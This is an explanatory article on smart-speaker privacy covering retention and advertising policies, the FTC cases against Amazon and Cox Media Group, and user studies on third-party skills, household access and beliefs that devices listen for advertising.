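| Text of requests | Amazon keeps it with the recordings, or for 30 days if the owner saves no recordings | Google keeps it for 18 months by default, or up to 24 hours if the owner turns history off |
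| Human review | People review a very small sample of interactions | People may read interactions, but hear audio only with the owner's separate consent |
| Advertising | Requests can influence advertisements, and owners can opt out | Google does not use interactions to show advertisements |

The table simplifies how owners opt out of advertising on Alexa. Amazon has one setting for advertisements it delivers itself and another for those delivered by skill developers and content providers such as radio stations. The first setting does not cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when the owner controls them through Alexa. With the second, Amazon passes the owner's choice on to the third parties, which are responsible for respecting it. They still receive an advertising identifier for other purposes, such as detecting fraud or avoiding repetition.

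Deletion also has limits. Amazon may keep using a system it trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. If the customer reports a problem with a request, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript. Owners of older devices could say "Delete everything I said today", but Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* warns that this does not work with Alexa+. Alexa+ users have to use the app or the website instead.

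Google's promise about advertising does not cover other services. If someone asks Gemini for Home to play a song on another service, that service's terms apply, and they may allow advertising. The promise does not cover the older Google Assistant either, and Google may use the text of requests to the Assistant to personalise advertisements. According to *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google also uses saved requests to train its generative AI models unless the owner turns history off. Someone who believes that Google keeps her requests only to answer them is therefore overlooking their use in training, even if she is right that Google won't use them for advertising.

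Google is introducing Gemini for Home gradually, so two people with the same speaker may be subject to different rules. Owners who think the text of their requests can influence the advertisements they see are right if their speaker still uses Google Assistant, but generally wrong if it uses Gemini for Home. The few owners who told Malkin and colleagues that the company did not save their audio were wrong in 2019. They would be right under Google's new default, although Google would still keep a transcript.

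### The case over children's recordings

A company's published rules are better evidence of what it has promised than of what it does. In May 2023 the US Department of Justice filed a complaint against Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The FTC alleged that Amazon had prevented parents from exercising their right, under a federal law on children's online privacy, to have their children's data deleted. It also alleged that Amazon had kept sensitive voice and location data for years and used it for its own purposes.

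The Justice Department announced that Amazon had agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million. The proposed order also required Amazon to delete children's inactive accounts. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the order would stop Amazon from using voice and location data to create or improve products after a customer asked Amazon to delete it. Amazon denied breaking the law, and because it settled, no court ruled on the claims.

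If the allegations were true, a parent could have understood what the delete button was supposed to do and still have been wrong about what happened after she pressed it. She would have misjudged the company's integrity rather than misunderstood the device. The case also involved children's recordings, which owners most wanted to protect. Of the owners who told Malkin and colleagues that they would delete at least one recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason, even though the children's requests were often as harmless as anyone else's.

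### Why owners seldom check

In the 2019 survey, 56% of participants did not know about the page where they could review their recordings, and almost half of those who knew about it did not know they could also delete recordings there. Fewer than 3% of all participants reviewed their recordings regularly.

In the study by Lau and colleagues, 15 of the 17 owners knew about the logs, but only one had deleted anything. Eleven used the logs mainly to see what they had said or whether anything funny had happened. One parent kept them to hear the children's voices again in later years, and another owner looked up what house-sitters had asked. Most of these people thought of the log as a record of their household rather than a way to find out about the company.

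Owners' objections also depended on what they thought was happening. Nearly 72% of the owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed had never had a privacy concern about their speaker. An owner who opposes the use of her requests for advertising but assumes it doesn't happen has no reason to look for it. When owners listened to their recordings, they usually found them dull. Those who knew how to delete recordings but had never done so said there was nothing they needed to remove. They judged each recording by whether it would embarrass them, but a company can learn from many unremarkable requests. The audit's personas attracted higher bids from advertisers after giving only the sample commands for popular skills.

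Some owners reasoned that Amazon or Google would protect their data to avoid losing customers. This is sensible, but it works only if customers can find out when the company breaks their trust. The company has less to lose if everyone relies on this reasoning and nobody checks.

Others had given up or preferred not to know. Eleven of the 17 owners whom Lau and colleagues interviewed accepted losing some privacy in return for convenience, often with resignation. Two had once worked hard to keep their data away from technology companies but stopped because finding alternatives took too much time. Five avoided thinking about privacy, and owners like them tended not to know about the privacy controls. One said, "I'm afraid to dig too much into it".

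Checking the logs would also have told owners little about advertising, because a voice log shows what the speaker recorded but not what the company did with it afterwards. Three of the owners took the logs as proof that their speaker recorded only commands. A non-user said that seeing the logs would not change their mind, which was a reasonable objection because the company under suspicion supplies the log. To find out about advertising, Iqbal and colleagues needed ten Echos and 31 rounds of visits to 200 websites. When they asked Amazon for its data, they waited about 12 days on average and never received some of the files they wanted. Another non-user knew how to monitor a speaker's traffic with a firewall but considered the extra work a reason not to buy a speaker.

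Amazon warns that deleting recordings may make the service worse, and one owner in the 2019 survey thought that Alexa understood requests less well after deletions. An owner who saves no recordings also loses the feature that recognises individual voices.

Owners rarely use these controls, but that does not mean they approve of what companies do. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 77.8% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it, and nearly a quarter planned to protect their privacy in ways they had learned about from the survey. People often overestimate what they will do when they answer hypothetical questions. But automatic deletion requires only one decision, whereas the researchers' extension retrieved a median of 1,850 interactions per owner, far more than most people would ever review by hand.

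## Do people know who else is involved when they speak to a device?

To judge whose interest a device favours, people need to know whose interests it could serve. Researchers have tested this knowledge by having people sort cards, draw the path of a request, or guess which company made the app they were hearing. Most people can name the company that made the speaker, but they often overlook the companies behind apps and light bulbs, and sometimes the people they live with.

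### Five older adults and a deck of cards

Cuadra and colleagues examined this question most closely, though their study was the smallest. Their participants were four women and one man, aged 62 to 85, who lived alone in New York City. Each received an Echo Show, an Alexa speaker with a screen, and used it for at least five weeks. By the time of the privacy interview, the researchers had interviewed them twice about the device and had access to their usage logs.

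The interviewer used 27 cards, each naming one part of an information flow. One card named the sender ("You"), four named recipients, four named types of data, and 18 gave conditions. The recipients were the participant's doctor, an Amazon employee, a contractor paid by Amazon, and a company whose skill the participant had used, such as Spotify. Participants first explained who each recipient was. They then judged whether it was appropriate for each recipient to have each type of data, and reconsidered some answers under new conditions, such as the recipient selling the data.

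The largest gap in their mental models appeared at the first step. None of the five connected Amazon's employees with building or monitoring Alexa. They thought of people in warehouses and delivery vans, and one said that the only Amazon she knew was "the ones that deliver packages to people's homes". Another was certain that an Amazon employee would know what she bought but could not hear her in her house.

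The wording of the card may explain some of this. Someone who hears "an Amazon employee" may well think of a driver, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, when these interviews took place. But one participant also said she was unsure what Amazon's role was. Another feared that Amazon was becoming too powerful, yet could only guess that its role in her speaker had something to do with storing her information.

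The interviewer then explained that an Amazon employee could be a computer scientist who programs the device. The judgments that followed therefore show what participants found acceptable after some correction:

| Information sent through Alexa | Acceptable for an Amazon employee or contractor | Acceptable for a skill's developer | Acceptable for the participant's doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
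| Questions the participant asked Alexa | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Interests inferred from using Alexa | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Times at which the participant used Alexa | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |

Some of these answers were hesitant or came with conditions, and two participants did not judge the developers. Still, participants' willingness to share depended on the information as well as the recipient. All five would give their doctor their health answers, but none would give the doctor a list of their interests. One explained that she might be on a dating site and not want him to know. Three objected to Amazon's staff knowing when they used the device, although Amazon logs the time of every request.

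When people considered particular recipients, they also raised objections that they hadn't raised when asked general questions. One woman said she didn't care who found out what she was saying or doing, but then accepted only two of the transfers in the table. Others became more willing to share when they heard a reason. One man hadn't wanted Amazon to know when he used the speaker, but he changed his mind when he heard that this could improve the product, as long as he could say yes or no first.

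Participants also had trouble telling Alexa from the companies that work through it. The researchers had set the default music service to Spotify's free plan, which did not let listeners request a particular song. When one woman didn't get the song she asked for, she blamed Alexa. Participants were also upset with Alexa when Spotify played advertisements. This is a misplaced interest, because Spotify was the one earning money from the advertisements. A listener who wants fewer of them needs to change the music plan rather than the speaker.

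One participant grew very attached to her device. She decorated it with white stones, wished it good morning and good night, and trusted it to watch her sleep and alert her if she sleepwalked. "I probably trust her more than I trust a lot of people," she said. Unlike her family, the device did not seem to judge her. She still did not want other people to see her questions and think she was "crazy", but anyone with the account's password could have read them. After the cards distinguished the device from the people who might receive her information, she accepted some transfers and rejected others.

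A study of five people cannot show how common these beliefs are. Cuadra and colleagues also deliberately recruited older adults from groups that tend to use less technology. The research team created the Amazon accounts and set up the speakers, so participants missed a step where most owners would see Amazon's name. They might have known more about Amazon's role if they had done the setup themselves.

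### Who made this skill?

Younger people who are comfortable with technology also struggle to tell which company is behind Alexa's voice. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang et al., 2019) reports a spring 2019 survey of 103 university students and 134 online workers, about half of whom owned an Alexa device. Of all participants, 62.4% thought that Amazon programs everything Alexa says, as did 68.9% of owners.

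Participants then watched two videos and said who would immediately learn what the person in the video had told Alexa. In the first, someone added a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart, and 46.8% of participants correctly said that only Amazon would learn this. The other two answer options both included a third party, so apparently many participants wrongly believed one was involved.

In the second video, a bedtime-story skill asked for the listener's name, and he answered "Benji". Both Amazon and the skill's developer would learn the name, but 41.4% of participants thought only Amazon would. When participants explained their answers, only a quarter showed that they understood the developer received the name directly. Another 11% thought Amazon had received the name and passed it on. One of them wrote of companies in general, "They all do it." This person correctly expected a third party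 to get the name but misunderstood how. A parent with the same misunderstanding might look for a sharing option in Amazon's settings, although the simplest protection is not to tell the skill the child's name.

The researchers then explained that other companies can develop skills, and excluded people who failed comprehension questions. The remaining participants watched five more videos and said whether each showed one of Amazon's own functions or a third-party skill. Most correctly attributed a joke to Amazon and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which opened with its host's voice, to a third party. But only 33.3% recognised that a baseball-score skill was a third party's, and only 3% recognised this for a skill the researchers had built that appeared to turn on parental controls.

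Random guessing would have produced the right answer about half the time. People who scored far below that seem to have assumed that Amazon made whatever they heard, at least when it sounded like something Amazon would offer, rather than simply being unsure. They had little reason to think otherwise, since neither Alexa's voice nor its light changed when a skill took over.

Major and colleagues were surprised that experienced owners often did worse. Among 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, only 22% recognised the baseball skill as a third party's, and 56.1% wrongly thought that only Amazon had learned Benji's name. But they did better on the shopping cart, which 65.9% correctly said only Amazon knew about. The most likely explanation is that frequent users had become more inclined to answer "Amazon", which is right for Amazon's own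 functions but not for third parties'. However, the group was small and consisted entirely of online workers, so it may have differed from the other participants in more than experience.

The same assumption could leave people open to deception. The researchers wrote and played a fake message saying that the speaker had lost its Wi-Fi connection and that the owner should hold down a button, which would have reset the device. 88.6% of participants thought it was a genuine system message, and some claimed to have heard it before. Most participants also thought that the sentence "There's a bug over there" could not open a skill, but it opened one that the researchers had built. A person could therefore start talking to a third party without meaning to and have no easy way of noticing.

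These tests used an older version of Alexa, and participants watched other people's conversations instead of having their own. Someone who has installed a skill may remember who made it. But Amazon can now choose a skill for a customer who hasn't named one, and that customer may have even less information about who is involved than the people in this survey had.

### The weather, a song and a light bulb

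People may not ask which other companies are involved if they think the speaker works alone. In interviews by Abdi and colleagues, 10 of the 13 people who discussed built-in functions, such as weather forecasts, thought the speaker handled these requests itself. One described it as a small brain. About half of all 17 participants believed their data stayed in the speaker. Of the 11 who used third-party skills, nine did not mention the skill's provider storing anything, and none mentioned that a provider such as Uber could see their data.

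Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021), in *Owning and Sharing*, found more awareness among 19 people in the UK, most of them students. They drew what happens when someone asks a speaker to give the weather forecast, play a song from Spotify, or switch on a light, then listed everyone who might know about the request. All 19 recognised that the forecast came from an outside source and that Spotify was involved in playing the song.

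The two studies' findings may differ because of how the researchers asked. Meng and colleagues named Spotify in the task and then asked for a list of everyone involved, whereas Abdi and colleagues asked people to describe how their own speakers worked. If so, many people know that Spotify is involved but don't think of it unless prompted, and they are rarely prompted when they ask for a song at home.

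Meng and colleagues explain that when someone asks a speaker to turn on a light bulb, the speaker usually sends the request to Amazon or Google, which forwards it to the bulb maker's servers, which tell the bulb to turn on. The bulb maker can therefore learn something about when people are at home. People in both studies misunderstood this process. In the study by Meng and colleagues, 15 of the 19 drew a process that took place entirely inside the home. Only five listed the bulb's manufacturer among those who might know about the request, and one listed the electricity company. Of the six people who told Abdi and colleagues about controlling other devices, five believed that the speaker communicated directly with those devices.

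Meng and colleagues suggest that people expect a device to involve a third party when they would need one to do the task themselves. They would need somebody's website to check the weather, but they could turn on a light alone. This is a sensible way to reason about an unfamiliar machine and is often right, but it fails when a company has inserted itself into something that people used to do alone.

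### What people think of third parties once they hear about them

People might not care that they have overlooked a company's involvement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy across the boundary*, surveyed 412 people in China and interviewed 40 of them about this. They told participants where an assistant would send each type of data and who would receive it, and participants rated the privacy risk from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

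| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| It stays on the device | 4.59 |
| It travels to other devices within the home | 4.55 |
| It travels over the public internet | 4.89 |
| The company that provides the assistant receives it | 4.66 |
| Other companies receive it | 4.85 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the results using a theory that people see private information as their own and treat anyone they tell as a co-owner who must follow their rules about passing it on. Perceived risk rose when data left the home or reached a company other than the provider. One interviewee compared sharing data with another company to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house".

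The ratings are less dramatic than this quotation. Telling people that their data would go to other companies raised the average risk rating by less than a fifth of a point compared with telling them it would go only to the provider. Participants rated the risk above the middle of the scale even when the data never left the device, which suggests they either distrusted the device or doubted that the data would stay there. Most participants had university degrees and were between 26 and 45, and the researchers warn that people in other countries may judge differently.

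The purpose of a transfer also mattered. People were less troubled when an assistant sent their location out of the home to call a taxi than when it sent out their account details to show a map. A taxi driver needs to know where to go. Similarly, the older woman who had used a stretching skill told Cuadra and colleagues that its maker did not need to know what she wanted to say or learn. "All they need is for me to do the exercise," she said.

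Promises to protect the data helped only in some cases. When participants heard that the data would be encrypted, they rated sending it over the internet about as risky as keeping it at home. Anonymising data before giving it to other companies lowered the risk ratings slightly, but for most types of data the ratings stayed higher than for data kept on the device. Some interviewees doubted that unknown companies would follow the rules, or that anonymous data would stay anonymous.

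Zhang and colleagues named the recipients, so their study shows how people judge third parties they know about, but not how often people recognise them. The earlier studies suggest that many people never make this judgment because they don't know a third party is involved. For example, a parent who thinks a bedtime story comes from Amazon won't know to object to a third party hearing her child's name.

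### Amazon or my brother?

Within a household, a device's most powerful principal is usually the account holder, who can review recordings and change settings, including for people who never chose to have the device. Of the 17 owners Abdi and colleagues interviewed, 14 had set up the speaker themselves, using accounts they already had for things like shopping or Android phones. They preferred to share one account across the household because it was convenient.

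This arrangement gives people a misleading sense of equality. Meng and colleagues interviewed six people who lived with a speaker on somebody else's account. Five called themselves owners, although they lacked the account holder's controls. One used the speaker for music and was surprised to realise during the interview that it was playing from her flatmate's Spotify account. Few of the study's 19 participants mentioned that the speaker kept a history of requests, so the others may not have known there was one for an account holder to see.

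The people Abdi and colleagues interviewed mostly feared hackers, government agencies and advertisers. Only a few saw a member of their own household as a potential threat, because they worried that somebody might overhear the code they used for purchases. But the people at home were a main concern in *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), for which Yue Huang and colleagues interviewed 26 Canadian adults in 21 households. According to LERSSE, the researchers' laboratory at the University of British Columbia (UBC), participants worried mostly about housemates seeing personal information and about other people misusing the speaker. Among outside threats, they were most concerned about what the company would do with their data.

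Again, the questions probably explain much of the difference. Abdi and colleagues asked who might want to exploit the speaker, which suggests criminals. People don't usually think of a brother as an attacker, even though many would rather he didn't read their calendar. Huang's team interviewed only people who shared a speaker, and asked them specifically about housemates as well as outsiders.

People's fears also varied with their knowledge. In UBC's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?*, Huang explains that participants with only a basic understanding of speakers focused on what their housemates might do. Those who understood the technology better worried more that it would fail, for example by mistaking one person's voice for another's and revealing private information. Less knowledgeable participants sometimes feared things that could not happen. One man worried that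 a relative would redial a number, but his speaker had no redial function.

The knowledgeable participants and the others were often describing different parts of the same problem, because a speaker that confuses two voices does harm only if someone else is there to use it. A person who thinks only about housemates may ask them not to touch the speaker but leave voice recognition off, while someone who thinks only about the technology may turn it on but never ask who has the password. The university's account gives no figures for how many participants held each view, but with 26 people in total the groups must have been small.

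Interviews by Abdi and colleagues show how people can miss a housemate's access because they misunderstand the technology. Six of the seven Google users interviewed had turned on voice recognition, which Google offered during set-up, compared with only two of the ten Amazon users, who were not offered it then. Some of those who hadn't turned it on thought their speaker could tell people apart anyway, because they confused recognising words with recognising voices. They could easily have assumed it would keep their reminders from other people in the house. The Google users who had turned the feature on said it could usually tell their voices from other people's but was far from perfect.

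LERSSE also reports that Huang's participants used similar all-or-nothing strategies to protect themselves from companies and from housemates. To use more precise protections, they would need to know which party they were worried about. For example, a purchase code can stop a housemate from ordering things but doesn't limit how Amazon uses the order, and a housemate with the account's password can still read the log after the user opts out of targeted advertising.

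### What guests think a smart home knows about them

Guests usually know even less about who controls a device, and hosts seldom tell them. None of the people Meng and colleagues interviewed reported telling a visitor about a speaker, or hearing about one from its owner. Visitors found out when they saw the speaker or somebody used it. One participant's visitors did not know about the speaker because of where it stood in the room.

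In *Roles Matter!* (2021), Marky, Prange and colleagues asked 30 people, most of them students, to draw how smart-home devices collect and store data. Half imagined their own homes, and half imagined visiting someone else's. Nine of the 15 people in the resident group drew companies or service providers, but only two of the 15 in the visitor group did.

Six of the visitors believed most devices would collect data about them only if they used the devices directly. They made an exception for cameras and motion sensors, whose purpose is easier to guess. Four visitors thought data would not be personal unless they had registered with the device. One gave the example of taking a beer from a smart fridge, which might record that a beer was missing but probably not who had taken it.

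The visitor may be right about the fridge's software, but he was thinking about whether a company could identify him and overlooked his host. A host who has only one guest can work out who took the beer. In other cases, a company may also be able to identify a guest because, as Marky and colleagues point out, connected devices can combine their data.

Residents and visitors are harder to compare than they look from the numbers. Only six people in the resident group reported owning smart-home devices, and the group included people who were merely interested in buying one. Four of the visitors owned devices themselves. The residents were also about 11 years older on average. Meng and colleagues, who studied only smart speakers, found that account holders, people who lived with them and visitors understood the system about equally well. Most of the account holders had received the speaker as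 a gift, and they had apparently learned little about how it worked from setting it up.

Visitors recognised some of the risks that hosts pose. Four told Meng and colleagues that they would avoid personal requests, such as health questions or phone calls, because the owner or someone nearby might have a record of them. Account holders and their housemates worried more about seeming rude. One said that using another person's speaker without asking was like taking food from their cupboards. This politeness limits what guests say to a speaker, but it doesn't help guests whose conversations the speaker records by mistake.

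### Conflicts of interest within a household

People who share a device may want different things from it. Meng and colleagues interviewed a lawyer whose partner had bought a speaker and put it in their living room without asking. The lawyer had never agreed to the terms of service and called the device "a potential spy in the house". The partner gained a convenient assistant, but the lawyer had to accept the microphone or argue about it. Another participant objected when a flatmate put a speaker in their kitchen, but later grew fond of it and came to feel like an owner.

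The account holder's choices usually decide such conflicts. Suppose a daughter sets up a speaker for her elderly mother and keeps the password to help with problems. The mother may want to ask about an embarrassing symptom, and the daughter may want to know if her mother is ill. If the speaker saves its history to the account, the daughter can find out even if her mother doesn't want her to. The device would then serve the daughter's interest over the mother's, even if neither had thought about it and Amazon had no stake in the outcome.

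Researchers have little direct evidence about how people judge sharing what they say to a device with family, friends or carers. Cuadra and colleagues considered including participants' children, friends and paid home health aides among the recipients on their cards, but cut them to keep the interviews to about an hour. So participants never said whether a daughter or a carer should see the questions they asked Alexa. Children's own views are also missing, because all of these studies interviewed adults. Parents and housemates mention children mainly as people who might cause trouble, for example by calling a parent's employer by accident.

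Sometimes a device's settings create a conflict that nobody intended. One person told Meng and colleagues that a speaker in their bedroom had suddenly started playing the sound of a horror film. Google's default settings let anyone on the same network connect to the speaker, and a flatmate had done so by accident. It took the owner a long time to work out what had happened. Both were embarrassed, and the owner said they did not want Google to cross the boundary between the two flatmates, which was a fair complaint about Google's choice of default.

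In other cases, someone arranges for a device to serve them without saying so. A participant in the study by Marky and colleagues had a landlord who installed a temperature and humidity sensor. The landlord said it would help the tenant decide when to air the room and turn on the heating. The tenant later learned that it also sent the readings to the landlord's laptop. When the room became too warm or too humid, the landlord came to the door and told the tenant to air it.

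## Why do so many people think their devices listen in order to sell them things?

Unlike the tenant, who eventually learned who was reading the sensor, people who suspect that a phone or speaker passes their conversations to advertisers seldom find out whether it does, so they judge from the advertisements they see. Typically, someone talks about a product she has never searched for, sees an advertisement for it soon afterwards, and concludes that a device was listening. She may have observed all of this accurately and still be wrong about why the advertisement appeared.

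### What people believe

In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance, then surveyed 886 daily smartphone users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in spring 2023. About 78% of the Americans, 67% of the Dutch and 53% of the Poles said they had received an online advertisement for something they had recently discussed offline. All participants, including those who had to imagine the experience, explained in their own words how it might happen before they saw a list of explanations and rated how likely each one was.

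Among the listed explanations, 72% of Americans rated a listening device as at least somewhat likely, compared with 55.8% of the Dutch and 57.1% of the Poles. For the other explanations, the survey gives average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more likely. The unprompted answers in the table come only from people who said they had received such an advertisement.

| Explanation | Unprompted, US | Unprompted, Netherlands | Unprompted, Poland | Rating, US | Rating, Netherlands | Rating, Poland |
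|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device was listening | 47.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% | 4.69 | 4.02 | 4.23 |
| Companies used data from online activity | 21% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 4.98 | 4.97 | 4.58 |
| The conversation made the advertisement more noticeable | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.12 |
| Coincidence | 9% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.51 |

Listening was the most common explanation people came up with themselves. But once they saw the list of explanations, people in all three countries rated online activity as more likely than listening, on average. Hardly anyone thought of the third explanation, which psychologists call priming, without being prompted, yet Americans gave it the highest rating. Many people evidently find several explanations plausible, and listening is the one that comes to mind first.

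People believed more strongly that their devices were listening if they had more often noticed advertisements that matched their conversations (correlations of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the country) or had heard more such stories from others (0.18 to 0.34). Belief was also stronger among people who remembered a shorter delay between the conversation and the advertisement (correlations with delay of −0.18 to −0.23). People who considered themselves good with technology were no less likely to believe it.

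People who believed their devices listen also tended to score higher on conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect secret plots (correlations of 0.28 to 0.38). Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people. The conspiracy scale included the statement that organisations closely monitor all citizens, which a person could agree with after reading an ordinary article about online advertising. Part of the link may therefore exist only because people who expect monitoring in general also expect it from their phones.

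Some of these links may also run the other way. Segijn and colleagues point out that people who already believe their devices listen may be quicker to connect an advertisement with a conversation, which would strengthen the belief. They also suggest that Europeans may be less inclined to believe it because they assume that privacy law forbids such listening.

*Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasoning from five discussion groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24. One participant described opening Facebook Marketplace after about an hour, "and suddenly all the rackets showed up for some reason". Another avoided talking about medical matters with their parents near a phone. A third didn't really care how companies used their data and took no precautions.

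Some participants knew that an assistant has to listen for its wake word and worried that it might therefore be recording all the time. One asked how anybody could know that an assistant wasn't still recording when it hadn't been turned on, and nothing on the screen would show whether it was.

Online platforms also do little to explain why they show people particular things. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed answers to a 2020 European Union consultation that asked whether people could find out why platforms recommended things to them. The information was insufficient according to 583 answers, and partly or fully sufficient according to only 58. People who answer such consultations are probably more dissatisfied than most. Still, people who cannot find out why they saw an advertisement have to guess, and a listening device comes to mind more easily than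 a chain of companies trading data.

### How often chance would produce a match

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has 30 conversations a week that mention a product. Suppose too that each conversation has a 2% chance of being followed by a matching advertisement, with no microphone involved. The chance that a given conversation has no match is 0.98, so the chance of no match all week is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times:

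- **One week:** 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45% chance of at least one match
- **Four weeks:** 1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 91% chance of at least one match

Among 1,000 people like this, about 450 would have a story to tell each week even if no phones were listening, and their friends would hear the stories too.

The 2% is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the chance were 0.2% per conversation, only about 6% of people would see a match in a given week, but about 96% would see one within a year. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, but a couple furnishing a flat may discuss sofas ten times in a week. Their matches would tend to come in clusters, and a cluster of sofa advertisements looks even less like chance than a single one.

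A match is evidence of listening only to the extent that listening makes a match more likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that her phone listens, and that a listening phone would certainly produce at least one match a month. She would have had a 91% chance of a match even if her phone didn't listen, so seeing one should raise her estimate only to about 11%.

She would learn much more by choosing one product in advance. Suppose a listening phone would produce a matching advertisement after 20% of conversations, and a phone that wasn't listening would do so after 2%. If she mentions the chosen product once and a match follows, her estimate of the probability that the phone is listening should rise from 10% to about 53%. The advertisement might be identical to one she noticed without choosing a product first, but then she had 120 chances to find a match instead of one.

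### What a believer would need to compare

People remember conversations that were followed by a matching advertisement. To judge whether the conversations led to the advertisements, they would also need to count the conversations with no matching advertisement and the advertisements for things they never mentioned. Even a complete count could mislead them, because people tend to talk about things they are already interested in. Someone who wants a new racket may mention it at dinner after watching matches online and visiting a sports shop's website. An advertiser needs only the online activity to show them an advertisement for rackets.

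A household could distinguish between the explanations with an experiment. It would list products that nobody at home has any interest in and choose half of them at random to discuss near the device. Nobody would mention the other half aloud or search for any product on the list. Someone who doesn't know which products were discussed would then count the advertisements for each product that appeared before and after the conversations.

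| If this is the explanation | What the count should show |
|---|---|
| Listening | More advertisements for the discussed products, but only when the device was in the room with its microphone working |
| Online activity | No difference in this experiment, but more advertisements for products that somebody searches for later, even if nobody mentions them aloud |
| Priming | No difference in the independent count, although people who took part in the conversations notice more advertisements for the discussed products |
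| Chance | A few matches for both sets of products, about equally often |

Choosing the products at random keeps what people discuss from depending on what they already want. The independent count controls for priming. The ban on searching would be the hardest rule to enforce, since one curious guest who looks up a product could spoil the result.

The experiment might also need to be very large. If listening raised the chance of a match from 2% to 20%, about 45 products in each half would usually be enough to detect it. If it raised the chance only to 4%, the household would need about 1,100 in each half. Few families would keep that up, so in practice the question falls to researchers who can examine what the devices send. (The Echo audit used a silent control for the same reason, but it tested the advertising use of deliberate requests, not of overheard conversation.)

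### Looking for secret recordings

The largest direct test, *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), examined the code of 17,260 Android apps and ran 9,100 of them on real phones. A program tapped through each app at random for up to 16 minutes while the researchers captured the data the app sent over the internet. They removed the standard encryption where they could and searched the data for sound, pictures and video. According to Gizmodo, the apps included Facebook's own and more than 8,000 others that send information to Facebook.

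Pan and colleagues found no app that sent audio, but they did find apps that sent pictures or video in ways users would not expect. The delivery app GoPuff, for example, recorded its screen while people used it and sent the video, which could include their postcode, to an analytics company. Android did not require the app to ask permission for this.

The test is good evidence that popular Android apps were not routinely uploading sound in 2018, but weaker evidence against more careful eavesdropping. The researchers could not detect speech that an app had turned into text. Two voice assistants they checked, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the text. An hour of steady talk comes to roughly 8,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text, which is half the size at which the researchers began inspecting transmissions individually. They also didn't test iPhones or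 what apps did in the background, and their program couldn't get past many login screens. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018) that the suspicion was "probably a rational fear", given what phones can do and how much data companies collect from them.

Some apps have used the microphone for tracking, though not to follow conversations. Fortune (2017) reported on researchers who found 234 Android apps that listened for ultrasonic beacons, signals too high for people to hear. A shop or a web page can play such a signal, and an app that detects it can determine where the phone is or which other devices belong to the same person. The researchers found beacons in 4 of the 35 shops they checked in two European cities. Someone who said at the time that an app was listening in order to track her could have been right.

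### Recordings that nobody asked for

Smart speakers do sometimes record conversations by mistake. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon, whose speaker used Microsoft's assistant. In test rooms in Boston and London, they used a camera to detect the lights that come on when a speaker wakes, and a router to record network traffic. They excluded every case where an actor had said the wake word.

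Researchers who played television shows to smart speakers found no evidence of constant recording. Averaged over all the shows, the speakers that woke by mistake most often did so 0.4 times an hour. The highest rate for a single show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. "I care about" could wake an Alexa speaker, and "I'm sorry" could wake Apple's HomePod. Nearly every time a speaker woke, it sent audio to the company's servers. Most of these recordings were short, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to catch something private.

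Newspapers had already spread a more alarming figure from the preliminary results. A Telegraph headline, reproduced in Northeastern University's *Smart speakers ‘accidentally’ record you up to 19 times per day*, put accidental recordings at up to 19 a day. Dubois and colleagues later improved their analysis and replaced those results.

The speakers' mistakes were inconsistent, which is a further reason to doubt that the speakers were built to catch talk about products. When the researchers replayed the dialogue that had woken a speaker, most mistakes recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. A speaker designed to respond to "sofa" should do so fairly reliably. The phrases that repeatedly woke a speaker tended to sound like its wake word, and the researchers found no clear evidence of secret wake words.

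Accidental recordings are also too rare to explain many matching advertisements. If a speaker made 0.4 accidental recordings an hour and each lasted five seconds, it would capture about two seconds of every hour of talk. Even if companies used all of it for advertising, they would miss almost everything a household said about products. The rate may differ in homes today, because family conversation differs from television dialogue and companies have changed their speakers since 2020, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much.

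Owners who suspect that a device recorded them at a particular time can sometimes check. Amazon's and Google's logs matched the activations the researchers had observed, but Apple and Microsoft did not let owners see the recordings stored on their servers.

### The company that said it was listening

In 2023 the American media company Cox Media Group (CMG) began telling small businesses that it could eavesdrop in the way so many people suspected. Its "Active Listening" service supposedly used artificial intelligence to pick out likely customers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes CMG's website: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." When businesses were sceptical, sales staff named Amazon, Google and Samsung among the sources of the voice data, and said that people had agreed to the recording by accepting their apps' terms.

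According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and CMG was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, at a large markup. CMG had promised advertisers that it would target people within 10 or 20 miles of their business, but the lists covered the whole country. In May 2026, the FTC announced settlements totaling $930,000 with CMG and two marketing firms that had helped it, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The FTC also rejected the argument about consent and said the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

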